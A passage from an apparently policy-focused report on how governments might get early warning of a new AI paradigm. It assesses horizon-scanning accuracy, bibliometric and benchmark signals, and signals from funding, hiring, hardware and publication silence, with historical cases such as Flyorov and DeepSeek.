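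In *Ten Years On* (2019), Sutherland and colleagues assessed what had happened to the 15 issues they chose in their first conservation scan in 2009. Five had become widely important, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to study the environment. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. Twelve conservation organisations had also become more aware of most of the issues.

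Eleven out of 15 is impressive for a list of subjects few people in the field knew about. But Sutherland and colleagues were assessing their own choices, and following up listed issues can't show how many important ones the list missed. For someone worried about a new AI paradigm, the missing ones matter most. The issues also had ten years to develop, and microplastics would have kept accumulating whether or not anyone noticed them in 2009, but a scan of AI has to be useful within months.

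Health services have tested their scanning more strictly. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004), Simpson and colleagues evaluated Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre the way researchers evaluate a medical test. The centre had predicted which new drugs, devices and procedures would have a large impact on the health service. Three to five years later, the researchers asked experts which ones had.

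The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that turned out to matter and had correctly passed over 73% of those that didn't. But its predictions of a large impact were right only 14% of the time, because few technologies have one. The percentages are consistent with about seven important technologies, of which the centre flagged five, and about 31 false alarms among more than 100 unimportant ones. With so few important cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 92%.

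Important AI methods are probably rarer still. Suppose one candidate in 200 would lead to a dangerous new paradigm, and a scanning team is as accurate as the health centre. Of 1,000 candidates, five would matter. The team would flag three or four of them, along with about 270 that don't matter, so only about 1.3% of its warnings would be right. This would still be useful if the next step were a quick check by a specialist, who would have fewer than 300 methods to look at instead of 1,000. But the warnings would be too unreliable to justify urgently alerting a minister.

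Simpson and colleagues added that an early-warning system may reduce the impact of the technologies it warns about, because it is partly meant to help control their adoption. Similarly, a government that restricted a dangerous AI method in time might appear to have raised a false alarm.

Health scanners can also follow a new drug through the required clinical trials and licence application, a public process that usually takes years. AI scanners lack this advantage because a new AI method can go from a paper to a product without anyone's permission. The closest equivalents are the reporting duties for large models, which start at a late stage.

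Long-range military forecasts offer some encouragement. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines predictions from the 1990s about the technology armies would have by 2020. Expert assessors used public information to compare the predictions with what had happened, and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. Accuracy differed considerably between technologies for gathering and processing information and those meant to have physical effects.

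Armed forces take decades to develop and buy equipment, so a well-informed writer in 1995 could see much of what was coming by looking at existing research programmes. The same approach might work for a new kind of chip, which needs factories and suppliers, but it is less promising for a training method that a few people could try next week. Like the conservation review, this kind of study scores only the predictions people made, so developments that no one predicted don't lower the score.

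### How well experts have forecast AI

Forecasts about AI have often been too cautious. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI systems would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The best system at the time solved about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. The system that reached it was a language model with extra training on mathematical text, so the forecasters had underestimated how well a modified version of a known method would work.

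The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022 with specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The specialists gave an 8.6% probability that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster was wrong to call something unlikely, but both groups also gave low probabilities to the results of other AI tests.

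Forecasts in the 2026 safety report now look slow too. Bengio and colleagues cite experts who gave AI an even chance of scoring 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of the benchmark's hardest problems. A system that can solve nearly all of those has presumably passed both marks, though the forecasts were for a different set of problems.

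The report's other main projection assumes that the length of software task an AI agent can complete 80% of the time will keep doubling every seven months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about 4.2 months. Over two years, task length would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and about 52-fold at the faster one.

In each of these cases, forecasters knew the technology, had a scored test, and could look at past results. Predicting when a different paradigm will arrive is harder because there may be no agreed test and no trend to extend. These underestimates suggest that planners shouldn't relax just because most experts think a new paradigm is far away, though they don't show that experts would underestimate it too.

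A few people have made predictions about methods and checked them later. Nathan Benaich, an AI investor, grades his own each year. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists among his past successes a prediction that transformers would achieve leading results beyond language. This was a good prediction about an architecture, made at least three years before governments began testing the models built on it. But the successes are weak evidence of his overall accuracy without a record of his failures.

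The 15 approaches from CETaS could be the basis of a better record. For each one, someone could write down now what it should be able to do in a year if it is going to matter, and later check whether it can. They would also need to list the advances that came from outside the 15, since that is the only way to estimate what the scan is missing. The conservationists waited ten years to review their list, but a government with 24 months of warning would have to review its own at least every few months.

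## Signals in papers, code and benchmark results

Academic AI researchers usually publish early and often release their code, so a government can look for a new paradigm in public material. (Companies publish less and leave other kinds of signs.) The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) tried this for science as a whole between 2011 and 2017, when it sponsored a research programme called FUSE. The programme started from the hypothesis that an emerging technology "leaves discernible traces" in papers and patents.

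That is probably true of AI, but an important method leaves much the same traces as thousands of others. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) reports that researchers submitted 30,045 papers in March 2026 alone to arXiv, the preprint server where most new AI work appears.

### What an outsider can count

The simplest approach is to look for new terms, using software that compares recent papers with older ones and lists the phrases that are spreading. This usually takes months, because a phrase has to appear in several papers before anyone can tell it from one team's jargon. It also fails when a method has no settled name. In July 2011, only eight papers in PubMed, the main medical database, covered a drug that would later cure over 90% of hepatitis C patients in trials, and all eight called it PSI-7977. US regulators approved it 29 months later as sofosbuvir. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on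 emerging research topics*, uses the case to illustrate his own detection software and admits that he chose it because it is famous. A new method can also take an existing word as its name, as the transformer did in 2017, when engineers had been writing about electrical transformers for over a century.

In *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, a FUSE team at BAE Systems, analysed the words around each term. They treated phrases like "we used X for" as a sign that X is mature, and frequent contrasts with existing work as a sign that it is new. They built more than 200 indicators and tested how well these predicted which terms would take off in patents within three years. For English-language patents, about half of their forecasts were right, and they identified about half of the terms that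 took off. The best predictors were measures of how fast a term was already spreading, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to detect a method before it spreads.

Citation bursts are a slower signal. A burst-detection program treats a topic as either quiet or busy and estimates when it switched, so it can only detect a burst that has already begun. Before then, there may be no citations to count. *LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke and colleagues, 2026) sampled two million papers from all fields and found that most still had no citations after five months. Anyone building on a paper has to read it, run experiments and write them up, so a burst is unlikely to show clearly in the first year. Bursts also tend to follow famous authors and fashionable subjects.

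Researchers moving into a topic are probably a better sign than citations, because changing subject takes much more effort than adding a reference. They can be counted by finding authors whose earlier papers were about something else. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) describes how large numbers of researchers moved to graphene from related subjects such as carbon nanotubes, after a 2004 discovery made graphene practical to produce. But such a move becomes visible only when people publish on the new topic, perhaps a year after they switch, and the count will miss an idea that three people are developing by themselves.

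Growing collaboration between existing topics may be an even earlier signal. Gracia describes AUGUR, a system that used this signal to forecast computing topics that first appeared between 2000 and 2011. In the early years its precision (the share of its forecasts that came true) reached 86% and its recall (the share of real cases it caught) reached 76%, but both were lower in later years. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) try to predict the impact of combinations of concepts that nobody has published yet. These methods seem best suited to hybrids, which combine known components.

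Code can reveal interest in a new method within days, usually measured by how many other projects copy or import its software. Google released code for the transformer in the same month as the paper, so outsiders could try it immediately. However, download counts are easy to inflate, and they favour methods that run on ordinary chips. I would give more weight to an independent reimplementation, in which a group with no link to the inventors writes working code for the method from scratch. People rarely spend weeks on that unless they think the method matters.

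### How a cluster method works

Cluster methods search for fast-growing groups of papers without anyone having to name the topic in advance. Klavans and colleagues applied one to 38.7 million papers from all of science.

1. They linked each paper to the papers it cites.
2. An algorithm sorted the papers into groups whose members cite each other much more than they cite outsiders. This produced 91,726 groups, each roughly corresponding to a research problem.
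3. They measured each group's share of all the papers published in a year. Growth was "exceptional" if the share rose by more than 8% a year from its previous peak. A group at its peak that went from 10 to 13 papers in every 100,000 over three years would qualify, since 1.3^(1/3) is about 1.09.
4. They gave each group a score to predict whether it would grow exceptionally over the next three years.

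The score is a weighted sum of four indicators, which they first put on a common scale:

score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × youth + 0.100 × newer references + 0.113 × top journals

Stage is higher if the group reached its peak share recently, and youth is higher if its papers are new. The other two indicators measure whether the group has started citing newer work and how many of its papers are in leading journals. Most of the weight therefore goes to groups that are already growing and have many recent papers.

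To judge accuracy, Klavans and colleagues used a standard from FUSE, based on storm forecasts three days ahead. Good forecasters catch about half of all storms, and about one in three of their warnings is right. For every 100 storms, that means 50 hits, 50 misses and 100 false alarms, which gives a score of 25%:

hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 50 / (50 + 100 + 50) = 25%

The method reached this standard in six of nine fields. In computing, 43% of the groups picked out by its forecasts from 2014 grew exceptionally (precision), compared with about 5% of all groups. The forecasts picked out 65% of the groups that grew exceptionally (recall). Eight of the top ten computing forecasts came true.

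These results make the method look better than it is. Klavans and colleagues had set the weights using data from 2013 and 2014, so they were partly testing the score on cases they had fitted it to. They also set the number of forecasts at one and a half times the number of groups that grew, which no forecaster would know in advance. And they left out groups with fewer than 20 papers a year, although a new paradigm would start out as one of these. When they included the small groups, the method fell short of the 25% standard in every year.

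A similar model went into public use in October 2021 with the *Map of Science* (2023), a free tool from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The model's precision was only about 10%, according to *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. In the observatory's newer data, under 9% of clusters had extreme growth, so the old forecasts may have been little better than random picks. The observatory has replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 features, and reports large gains. But it tested the network on clusters held back from the same years as the training data, which is easier than forecasting future years.

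The map is also slow to recognise a new topic. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* explains that a paper does not help define clusters until it is more than 1,000 days old. Until then, the software adds it to the existing cluster it is most closely linked to. The software also dissolves clusters with fewer than 50 papers, and CSET last redrew the whole map in 2025. Under these rules, the transformer paper would have begun to shape clusters in March 2020, two months before GPT-3. That 33-month delay is longer than the entire 24-month warning time in the illustrative example. The map would be more useful to an official who has already heard about a method and wants to know who works on it.

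### How well people can forecast AI topics

AI topics can stay small for years and then grow quickly. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" in their keywords. That number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Most of this growth came after ChatGPT made language models famous.

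Khanbayov and Kurban then looked for a pattern in publication counts that tends to come before a surge. They fixed their criteria using data from 2017 to 2021 and tested them on surges between 2023 and 2025. Of the topics that fitted the pattern, 27% surged, compared with 13.5% of all topics, and the pattern caught 63% of the surges. The topics that fit it for 2026 to 2028 are reasoning, agents, multimodal language models, language models that look up documents, and world models. Of these, only world models are a serious candidate to replace language models, and investors are already backing Yann LeCun's work on them.

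Li and Jacobson tried to identify important papers individually, by training a model to predict citations from a paper's title, abstract and date. Using only information from before 2024, the model ranked 62,555 papers from early 2024. The top 5% of its list, about 3,100 papers for an analyst to read, received 36.7% of all the citations over the next two years. Experts' first impressions are not obviously a better guide. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between reviewers' scores and later citations across 1,000 highly cited conference papers, compared with 0.427 for an AI model trained to predict impact.

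Such models learn which kinds of papers attracted citations in the past, so they may do worst on papers that introduce a new paradigm. Cao and colleagues' model made errors about 11% larger on papers from 2018 to 2020 than on papers from the years it had trained on. *BackTrend* (2026) tested whether AI systems could recover the early signs of 25 AI topics that had since matured. Every system scored low, even though some may have learned in training how the topics turned out.

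Ranking topics by the number of researchers they gain favours topics that are already popular. A topic with 1,000 researchers needs to grow by only 10% to gain 100 people, while a topic with five would have to become 21 times as large. Ranking by percentage growth instead favours very small topics, where a rise from one paper to three counts as tripling but is usually noise.

The transformer shows how this can hide an important method. Klavans and colleagues used data up to 2018 to list the ten groups of AI papers most likely to grow. The list included image captioning, hate speech detection and word embeddings, but no group for transformers, although the paper that introduced them had been out for about 18 months. Specialists were already using transformers in 2018, including in Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT. Papers that used them were probably scattered across groups about translation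 and other problems, while convolutional networks, an older method, had their own group of 4,238 papers.

Diffusion models, which generate images, started even more slowly. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published the idea in 2015, but Khanbayov and Kurban found almost no papers about it before 2021 at the five conferences, and about 2,100 in 2025. For more than five years, a count of papers would have made the idea look unimportant.

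The quality of most lists of emerging topics is hard to judge because hardly anyone checks them afterward. Gracia surveyed public sources in September 2026 and found no commercial provider or public programme that publishes evaluations of its own past lists. Klavans and colleagues planned to score their 2018 forecasts once they had data through 2021, but Gracia found no published scores.

Gracia proposes that forecasters seal a list of fixed length in advance, along with the rule for judging it and the candidates they chose from. The candidates are needed to estimate how many picks would succeed by chance. When he tested his software on medical research from 2017 to 2022, 85 of the 120 topics it picked at least tripled their yearly number of papers within three years. Random picks from all medical topics would have produced about 2 successes, while random picks from the software's own shortlist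 would have produced about 27. The software therefore did more than 40 times better than chance by the first measure, but its final choices from the shortlist were only about three times better. Gracia already knew the outcomes when he developed the software, he hasn't published how it works, and the first of his sealed lists won't be judged until 2029. A government could still copy the procedure now, with a list of AI methods and a much shorter deadline.

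### Automated scanning in the British government

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has automated much of its scanning. Its analysts used to review up to 800 articles a month, and about 1% were useful. The civil service Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future* describes the new system, which sorts through more than 300,000 articles a month. Software groups papers into 1,000 topics and 50,000 sub-topics, then looks for papers with only weak links to the rest. It filters articles by date and by more than 200 key phrases, and a language model assesses documents against set criteria. The share of articles that analysts find useful has risen to "up to 40%".

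Looking for weakly linked papers is a good idea because it favours work that doesn't yet belong to a popular topic. The key phrases may reduce that benefit somewhat, since someone had to choose them before knowing what a new method would be called.

The 40% is Dstl's own figure for its best results, and it covers only the articles that reach analysts. Dstl could estimate how many useful articles it misses by having analysts read a random sample of the rejected ones. If 2 out of 500 were useful, that would suggest roughly 1,200 useful articles among 300,000 rejected ones.

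The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has worked with the former business department on simpler software, which searches large amounts of text for new terminology and flags key phrases for human scanners. *Automating Horizon Scanning using Artificial intelligence (AI)*, by GO-Science's emerging technology team, describes the software but gives no accuracy figures.

### Benchmark signals that don't depend on language

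A benchmark result becomes public as soon as the paper does, so it can give an earlier signal than citations or clusters. But a record score now often just reflects a better language model, and a new paradigm may well score lower at first. It makes more sense to check how few resources a system needed to reach its score, and whether it can keep learning.

| Signal | Existing test | Reading that should prompt a closer look |
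|---|---|---|
| Learns a new task from little experience | Atari 100k, with about two hours of play on each of 26 video games | The best published score after a tenth of the play, or about 12 minutes per game |
| Keeps learning after training | Continual World, in which a simulated robot arm learns ten tasks in sequence | Learns the tenth task with half the usual practice, and still does the first nine almost as well as before |
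| Copes with unfamiliar environments | Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels | Does nearly as well on a game left out of its training as on the others |
| Scores highly with a very small model | ARC-AGI, puzzles about patterns in coloured grids | Matches the best score from a year earlier with a tenth of the parameters and training computation |

Nobody has tested the readings proposed in the last column, and a government should adjust them if they produce too many alerts or none.

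Beating people at Atari 100k would be a poor trigger, because the program EfficientZero already outscored them on at least half of the games in 2021. A program that needed only a tenth of the experience would be much more surprising. The amount of experience needed is also the measure to watch if Steven Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, since people learn from far less data than language models do.

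A system can avoid forgetting by storing a separate network for each task, so anyone using Continual World should also check that the system's memory use stays roughly constant. Researchers using Procgen usually test a system on new levels of a game it has already played, but a game left out of training entirely is a much harder test. Whittlestone and Clark suggest a similar comparison for image recognition, setting scores on ordinary photographs against scores on harder sets that include cartoons or sculptures of the same things.

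The tenfold reading for small models is well outside the usual trend. Byrnes cites estimates that the computing power language models need for a given performance falls by a factor of about three or four each year. Testers should also count the computing power a model uses while answering, because a small model can make up for its size by trying many times. Even then, a striking score from a small model often has an ordinary explanation, so testers should check it before warning anyone.

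Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so it might not have stood out in any of these readings in 2017. A public laboratory could check any promising method for the same pattern by training it at three small sizes on a few chips. If the method improved faster with size than existing ones, it would deserve a closer look even if its largest version still performed worse.

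To notice a program that was good only at designing pathogens, the laboratory would also have to follow results in fields such as protein design and employ biologists who could interpret them.

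## Signals in people, money, hardware and secrecy

A research group that publishes nothing still has to hire people, pay them and run its experiments on some kind of machine. Whittlestone and Clark argued that these inputs can sometimes give an earlier warning than test results. One pilot project they suggested was monitoring how much of the available talent, computing power and data each organisation controls.

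### People

Governments have tracked secret research through its staff before. After Germany's defeat in 1945, American and British intelligence officers tried to follow the Soviet atomic project by finding out which German scientists it had recruited. The CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* explains that this was difficult because the Soviet Union was recruiting many hundreds of Germans and Austrians for all sorts of programmes. Even so, by the end of the year the officers had worked out that well over a hundred technicians were meant for atomic work. Their early results encouraged the US Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test explosion two years before anyone expected one.

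But a government can't tell much about how the work is going from a list of recruits. According to the historian David Holloway (1996), the US had very little information in the late 1940s about Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb, and estimates of when the first one would be ready differed widely.

Senior AI researchers are much easier to follow, because their departures make the news. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, announced a company called Safe Superintelligence in June and had raised $1 billion by September. Yann LeCun's departure from Meta also became public months before his new company announced its funding.

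Most departures are not such a signal, though. All eight inventors of the transformer eventually left Google. One of the first to leave, Illia Polosukhin, co-founded an AI company in 2017 that soon became a blockchain business. Most of the others stayed until 2021 or later, after GPT-3 had shown what the method could do. So even an official who had known to follow these eight people would have had a false alarm, and then several alarms that came too late.

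Job advertisements can reveal a change of direction early. If a language-model company starts advertising for analogue circuit designers, it may be trying something new. The change in hiring matters more than the specialism. Google DeepMind has employed neuroscientists for most of its history, so an advertisement for another would not necessarily indicate a new approach.

Officials could also look for groups that stop presenting at conferences, but they would have to wait to tell a real stop from a chance gap. Suppose a group averages four papers a year, at random times. The chance that it publishes nothing for six months is e^(−2), or about 14%, and the chance that it publishes nothing for a year is e^(−4), or about 2%. Among 1,000 such groups, about 18 would have an empty year by chance. A group that averages one paper a year has a 37% chance of an empty year.

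### Money

Several firms have raised large sums to develop alternatives to language models. The amounts below come from company statements or press reports as of spring 2026.

| Firm | Founders | Stated method | Funds raised | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, Paris | Yann LeCun and colleagues | World models that predict the important features of a scene instead of every detail | $1.03 billion | LeCun's papers and code; the firm has promised to publish more |
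| Ineffable Intelligence, London | David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero | Reinforcement learning from a system's own experience instead of human data | About $1 billion | Silver's earlier papers, and little about the new work |
| Safe Superintelligence, US and Israel | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy | Undisclosed | About $3 billion | Almost nothing technical |
| Flapping Airplanes, US | Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith | Learning from far less data | $180 million | A clear goal, with few details of the method |
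| Unconventional AI, US | Naveen Rao and colleagues | New computers, including analogue ones, that use much less energy | $475 million | The founders' earlier research on hardware and software |
| Stanhope AI, London | Rosalyn Moran, Karl Friston and colleagues | World models that learn by inference and keep updating | Several million pounds | The founders' academic papers on how brains might do this |

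These firms are plainly visible. Most had famous founders, but the founders of Flapping Airplanes were little known outside their field and still raised $180 million openly. But the table can include only firms that somebody has reported on. A team of ten with $3 million from a discreet investor wouldn't appear in it, and nobody knows how many such teams there are.

The firms' methods are much harder to see than the firms themselves. An official could learn much about AMI's approach from LeCun's papers, but Safe Superintelligence, which has raised the most money, has disclosed the least. In a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how machines might learn to generalise as people do. Sutskever replied that he had many opinions about this, but that it was one of the ideas people in the field no longer discuss freely.

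Stanhope is somewhere in between. Digital Watch's *Hybrid AI could reshape robotics and defence* reports the firm's claim that its systems continuously update an internal map, which describes a goal more than a technique. It also says the company is reportedly working with European governments on drones. If so, some officials may already know more about the method than the public does, and a monitoring team could ask them. Public funds could also ask such firms for a technical description before investing.

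National totals won't show any of this, so someone has to look at individual deals. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* puts private investment in AI start-ups at $150.79 billion in 2024, and a $1 billion round is less than 0.7% of that. A reasonable rule might be to look into any firm that raises over $100 million before it has a product. That would catch five of the six firms in the table and miss Stanhope. It would also catch companies building ordinary language models, but an analyst could usually rule these out in an afternoon.

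### Hardware

A large training run is hard to hide from the companies that supply it. Stanford University's review repeats reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, at $10,000 each, for about 100 days. It also cites an estimate that the run used 50 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, an average of about 21 megawatts. By contrast, Steven Byrnes expects a brain-like system to need ten H100 chips, which would draw about 7 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower.

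Orders for accelerators, the chips that do most AI calculations, can show who is preparing to scale something up, but not what it is. They are most useful when the buyer is new, because everybody expects a frontier developer to order another 50,000 chips.

Cloud providers know how many accelerators each customer rents and for how long. A government could ask them to look for sudden growth in use rather than high total use. Suppose a small firm goes from 8 H100s to 800 in six months. Running all 800 chips at full speed, it would still need about 145 days to reach the EU's higher reporting threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so an alert based on growth could come months before a legal duty to report. Most of these alerts would have a harmless explanation, such as a popular new app that needs more chips to serve its users.

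Specialised chips would give a more distinctive sign. Neuromorphic chips imitate networks of brain cells, analogue chips calculate with continuous electrical quantities instead of ones and zeros, and optical chips calculate with light. All three have small markets. Intel has supplied its Loihi 2 neuromorphic chip mainly to members of a research community, and the large system it announced in 2024 used 1,152 of these chips. An order for 5,000 from an unknown firm would stand out. A firm that designs its own chip must wait months for a factory to make it, which gives governments more time to notice. But some analogue designs work well on older production lines, so many more factories could make them than could make the latest accelerators.

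Watching the main suppliers may not be enough. After the Second World War, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, claimed the US controlled 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that the Soviet Union had hardly prospected for uranium until then. Once it looked, it found large deposits in its zone of Germany and eventually had all it needed.

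None of these signals would help detect a method that runs on ordinary equipment. Thousands of organisations now have more than the eight graphics processors that the transformer's inventors used, and a frontier developer could use chips it already owns.

### How Georgy Flyorov inferred a secret bomb project

Sometimes missing research is a signal. The best-known case involves Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who worked under Igor Kurchatov in Leningrad. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei can split without anything striking them. Germany invaded the following year, most Soviet nuclear research stopped, and Flyorov joined the air force, where he learned to service aircraft.

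Georgii Flerov kept trying to follow the research on uranium. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded that other countries had classified the work and were building an atomic bomb.

Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes a Soviet account in which the lack of any American response to the 1940 discovery also helped convince the Soviets that the US was working on a bomb. He points out that the Americans may have stayed silent simply because the Soviet Union then had a pact with Nazi Germany.

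In December 1941 Flyorov got permission to travel to Kazan, where he urged leading scientists to restart nuclear research. He then sent Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin in April 1942. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that if the West got the bomb first, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work.

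Flyorov was right that there was a secret project, but the papers had begun to disappear because physicists were censoring themselves, as the historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had tried to arrange this in 1939, but a French team published anyway. In April 1940 an American admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt was necessary, since the government would do nothing. That June two physicists at Berkeley published a result that others recognised as a step towards a bomb. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled all publication of American fission research.

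President Roosevelt did not approve serious work on a bomb until October 1941, 16 months later. If Flyorov had noticed the silence in the summer of 1940, he would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong, because the silence then showed only that American physicists feared a bomb might be possible.

It is also uncertain whether his letters changed anything. Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of wartime science, recalled them as an essential factor in the Soviet decision. But the museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, doubted that anyone could tell whether the letter would have made a difference by itself.

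Moscow already had much better evidence. In October 1941, six months before Flyorov wrote to Stalin, a spy had supplied a secret British report which concluded that a bomb could be built within a few years. Holloway says nobody acted on it because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the report was a trap. Stalin ordered a small project on 28 September 1942, after further intelligence about German work, and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

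Flyorov wrote to Stalin 22 months after the silence began in June 1940. Stalin ordered the small project 5 months later, and the crash programme began 35 months after that. The total response time was therefore 62 months, while the warning time was 61 months, from the start of the silence to the first US bomb test in July 1945. Flyorov could have noticed the silence sooner, but nearly two-thirds of the delay came after his letter.

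### Why silence means less in AI

In AI, a group that stops publishing probably has a commercial reason. Google published the transformer, but OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method from its 2023 technical report, citing competition as well as safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews, including a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Stanford University's review now treats confidential code, data and architecture as a defining feature of closed models.

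The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics rate how much leading developers disclose, also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the questions changed between editions. The total number of AI papers has kept rising, but the secrecy is concentrated in companies with large numbers of chips, which are best placed to scale up a new method.

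A made-up example shows how much this weakens Flyorov's inference. Suppose 2 of 100 research groups have made a dangerous breakthrough and both stop publishing. If only one of the other 98 also stops, a silent group has a two in three chance of having made the breakthrough. If 38 of the others stop to protect their products, the chance falls to 2 in 40, or 5%.

Officials could look for a more specific pattern, in which several unconnected groups report promising early results with the same method, then stop publishing on it while they continue to publish on other subjects. This would resemble what Flyorov noticed, which was the disappearance of an entire subject rather than the silence of one laboratory. A shared commercial interest could still explain the pattern, but the pattern would justify a few phone calls. Officials could notice it only if there had been enough papers on the method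 for their absence to stand out.

### Which signals to watch first

Nobody has measured how well these signals work for AI, so the ranking below is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Rank | Signal | Lead time | False alarms | Cost | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large early investments, and senior researchers leaving to start firms | Months or years before a large system | Many, but quick to check | Low | Low |
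| 2 | Orders for specialised chips | Perhaps a year or more | Few, because the market is small | Moderate | Moderate, since suppliers would have to share information |
| 3 | Sudden growth in orders for accelerators or in cloud use | Weeks or months | Many | Moderate | High if providers name customers |
| 4 | Hiring in unusual specialisms | Possibly a year or more | Many, and hard to check | Low | Low for job advertisements, high for tracking individuals |
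| 5 | A subject disappearing from publications | Possibly years, minus about a year to notice | Very many | Low | Low |

Investments and departures rank first mainly because a small team could start monitoring them next week without new powers. Specialised chips would be a clearer signal, but only for paradigms that need them. Cloud use covers many more methods and might be the only sign of a firm that discloses little, so it would rank higher if providers agreed to share information.

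Combining signals helps less than it might seem to, because the signals often have the same cause. Firms that have just raised a lot of money tend to hire people and rent chips. If one firm in ten raises a large sum and one in ten makes unusual hires, more than one in a hundred will probably do both.

### The objection from open science

Many researchers would object to a government that kept lists of what they work on and whom they hire. They could respond by publishing less or splitting their chip orders, which would make a new paradigm harder to detect. International students might choose to study in another country. Most of the people being watched would be doing harmless work.

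Some evidence supports this worry. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department's China Initiative looked for economic espionage, including in universities. For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the US. They found that 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 45% of those who had won federal grants wanted to avoid applying for them. Federal grants leave public records, so the initiative may have made some research harder to see. However, it led to criminal prosecutions, and a government reading about start-up funding is unlikely to frighten people nearly as much.

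Governments can learn a lot without tracking individuals. Funding announcements, company accounts, job advertisements and papers are already public. Cloud providers could report every quarter how many customers had increased their use more than fifty-fold, without naming any of them. If the number rose from 3 to 30, officials would have a reason to ask questions. A single dangerous customer would not change the total much, so the government would also need a legal way to get a customer's name when it had specific grounds for suspicion. Whittlestone and Clark accept that some security monitoring will need classified data or confidential information from companies.

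Openness also has risks. Weart recounts that the French paper of April 1939 prompted scientists in both Britain and Germany to alert their governments to uranium. A year later, American physicists withheld a measurement showing that carbon, which is cheap and plentiful, would work in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that it wouldn't and used a rare form of hydrogen instead, which they could never get enough of. A researcher who discovers a dangerous AI method might therefore have a good reason not to publish it. Governments could make withholding it safer by offering researchers a confidential way to report it.

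## Watching AI research in other countries

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a language model that surprised American investors and, by their own account, senior American officials. The company had been publishing papers and models for more than a year, so the episode is a fair test of how well outsiders follow freely available foreign research.

### How DeepSeek came as a surprise

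Liang Wenfeng, who ran the hedge fund High-Flyer, started accumulating thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, according to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. DeepSeek began in 2023 as his side project, and High-Flyer paid for it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Chinese media profile the new company |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2, an open-weight model that costs about a seventieth as much to run as GPT-4 Turbo, and starts a price war in China |
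| July 2024 | Liang gives a long interview to a Chinese technology outlet |
| Autumn 2024 | Some Pentagon employees reportedly try DeepSeek's chatbot |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek previews its first reasoning model, and an English translation of the interview appears |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, with a technical report that gives the cost of training it |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1 |
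| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia loses $589 billion in market value in a day |
| 28 January 2025 | The White House says that the National Security Council is "looking into" DeepSeek |

Two changes to the transformer made V2 cheap. The first let the model use only 5–13% of the usual memory for the text it was working on. The second divided much of the network into small "experts" and ran only a few of them for each word.

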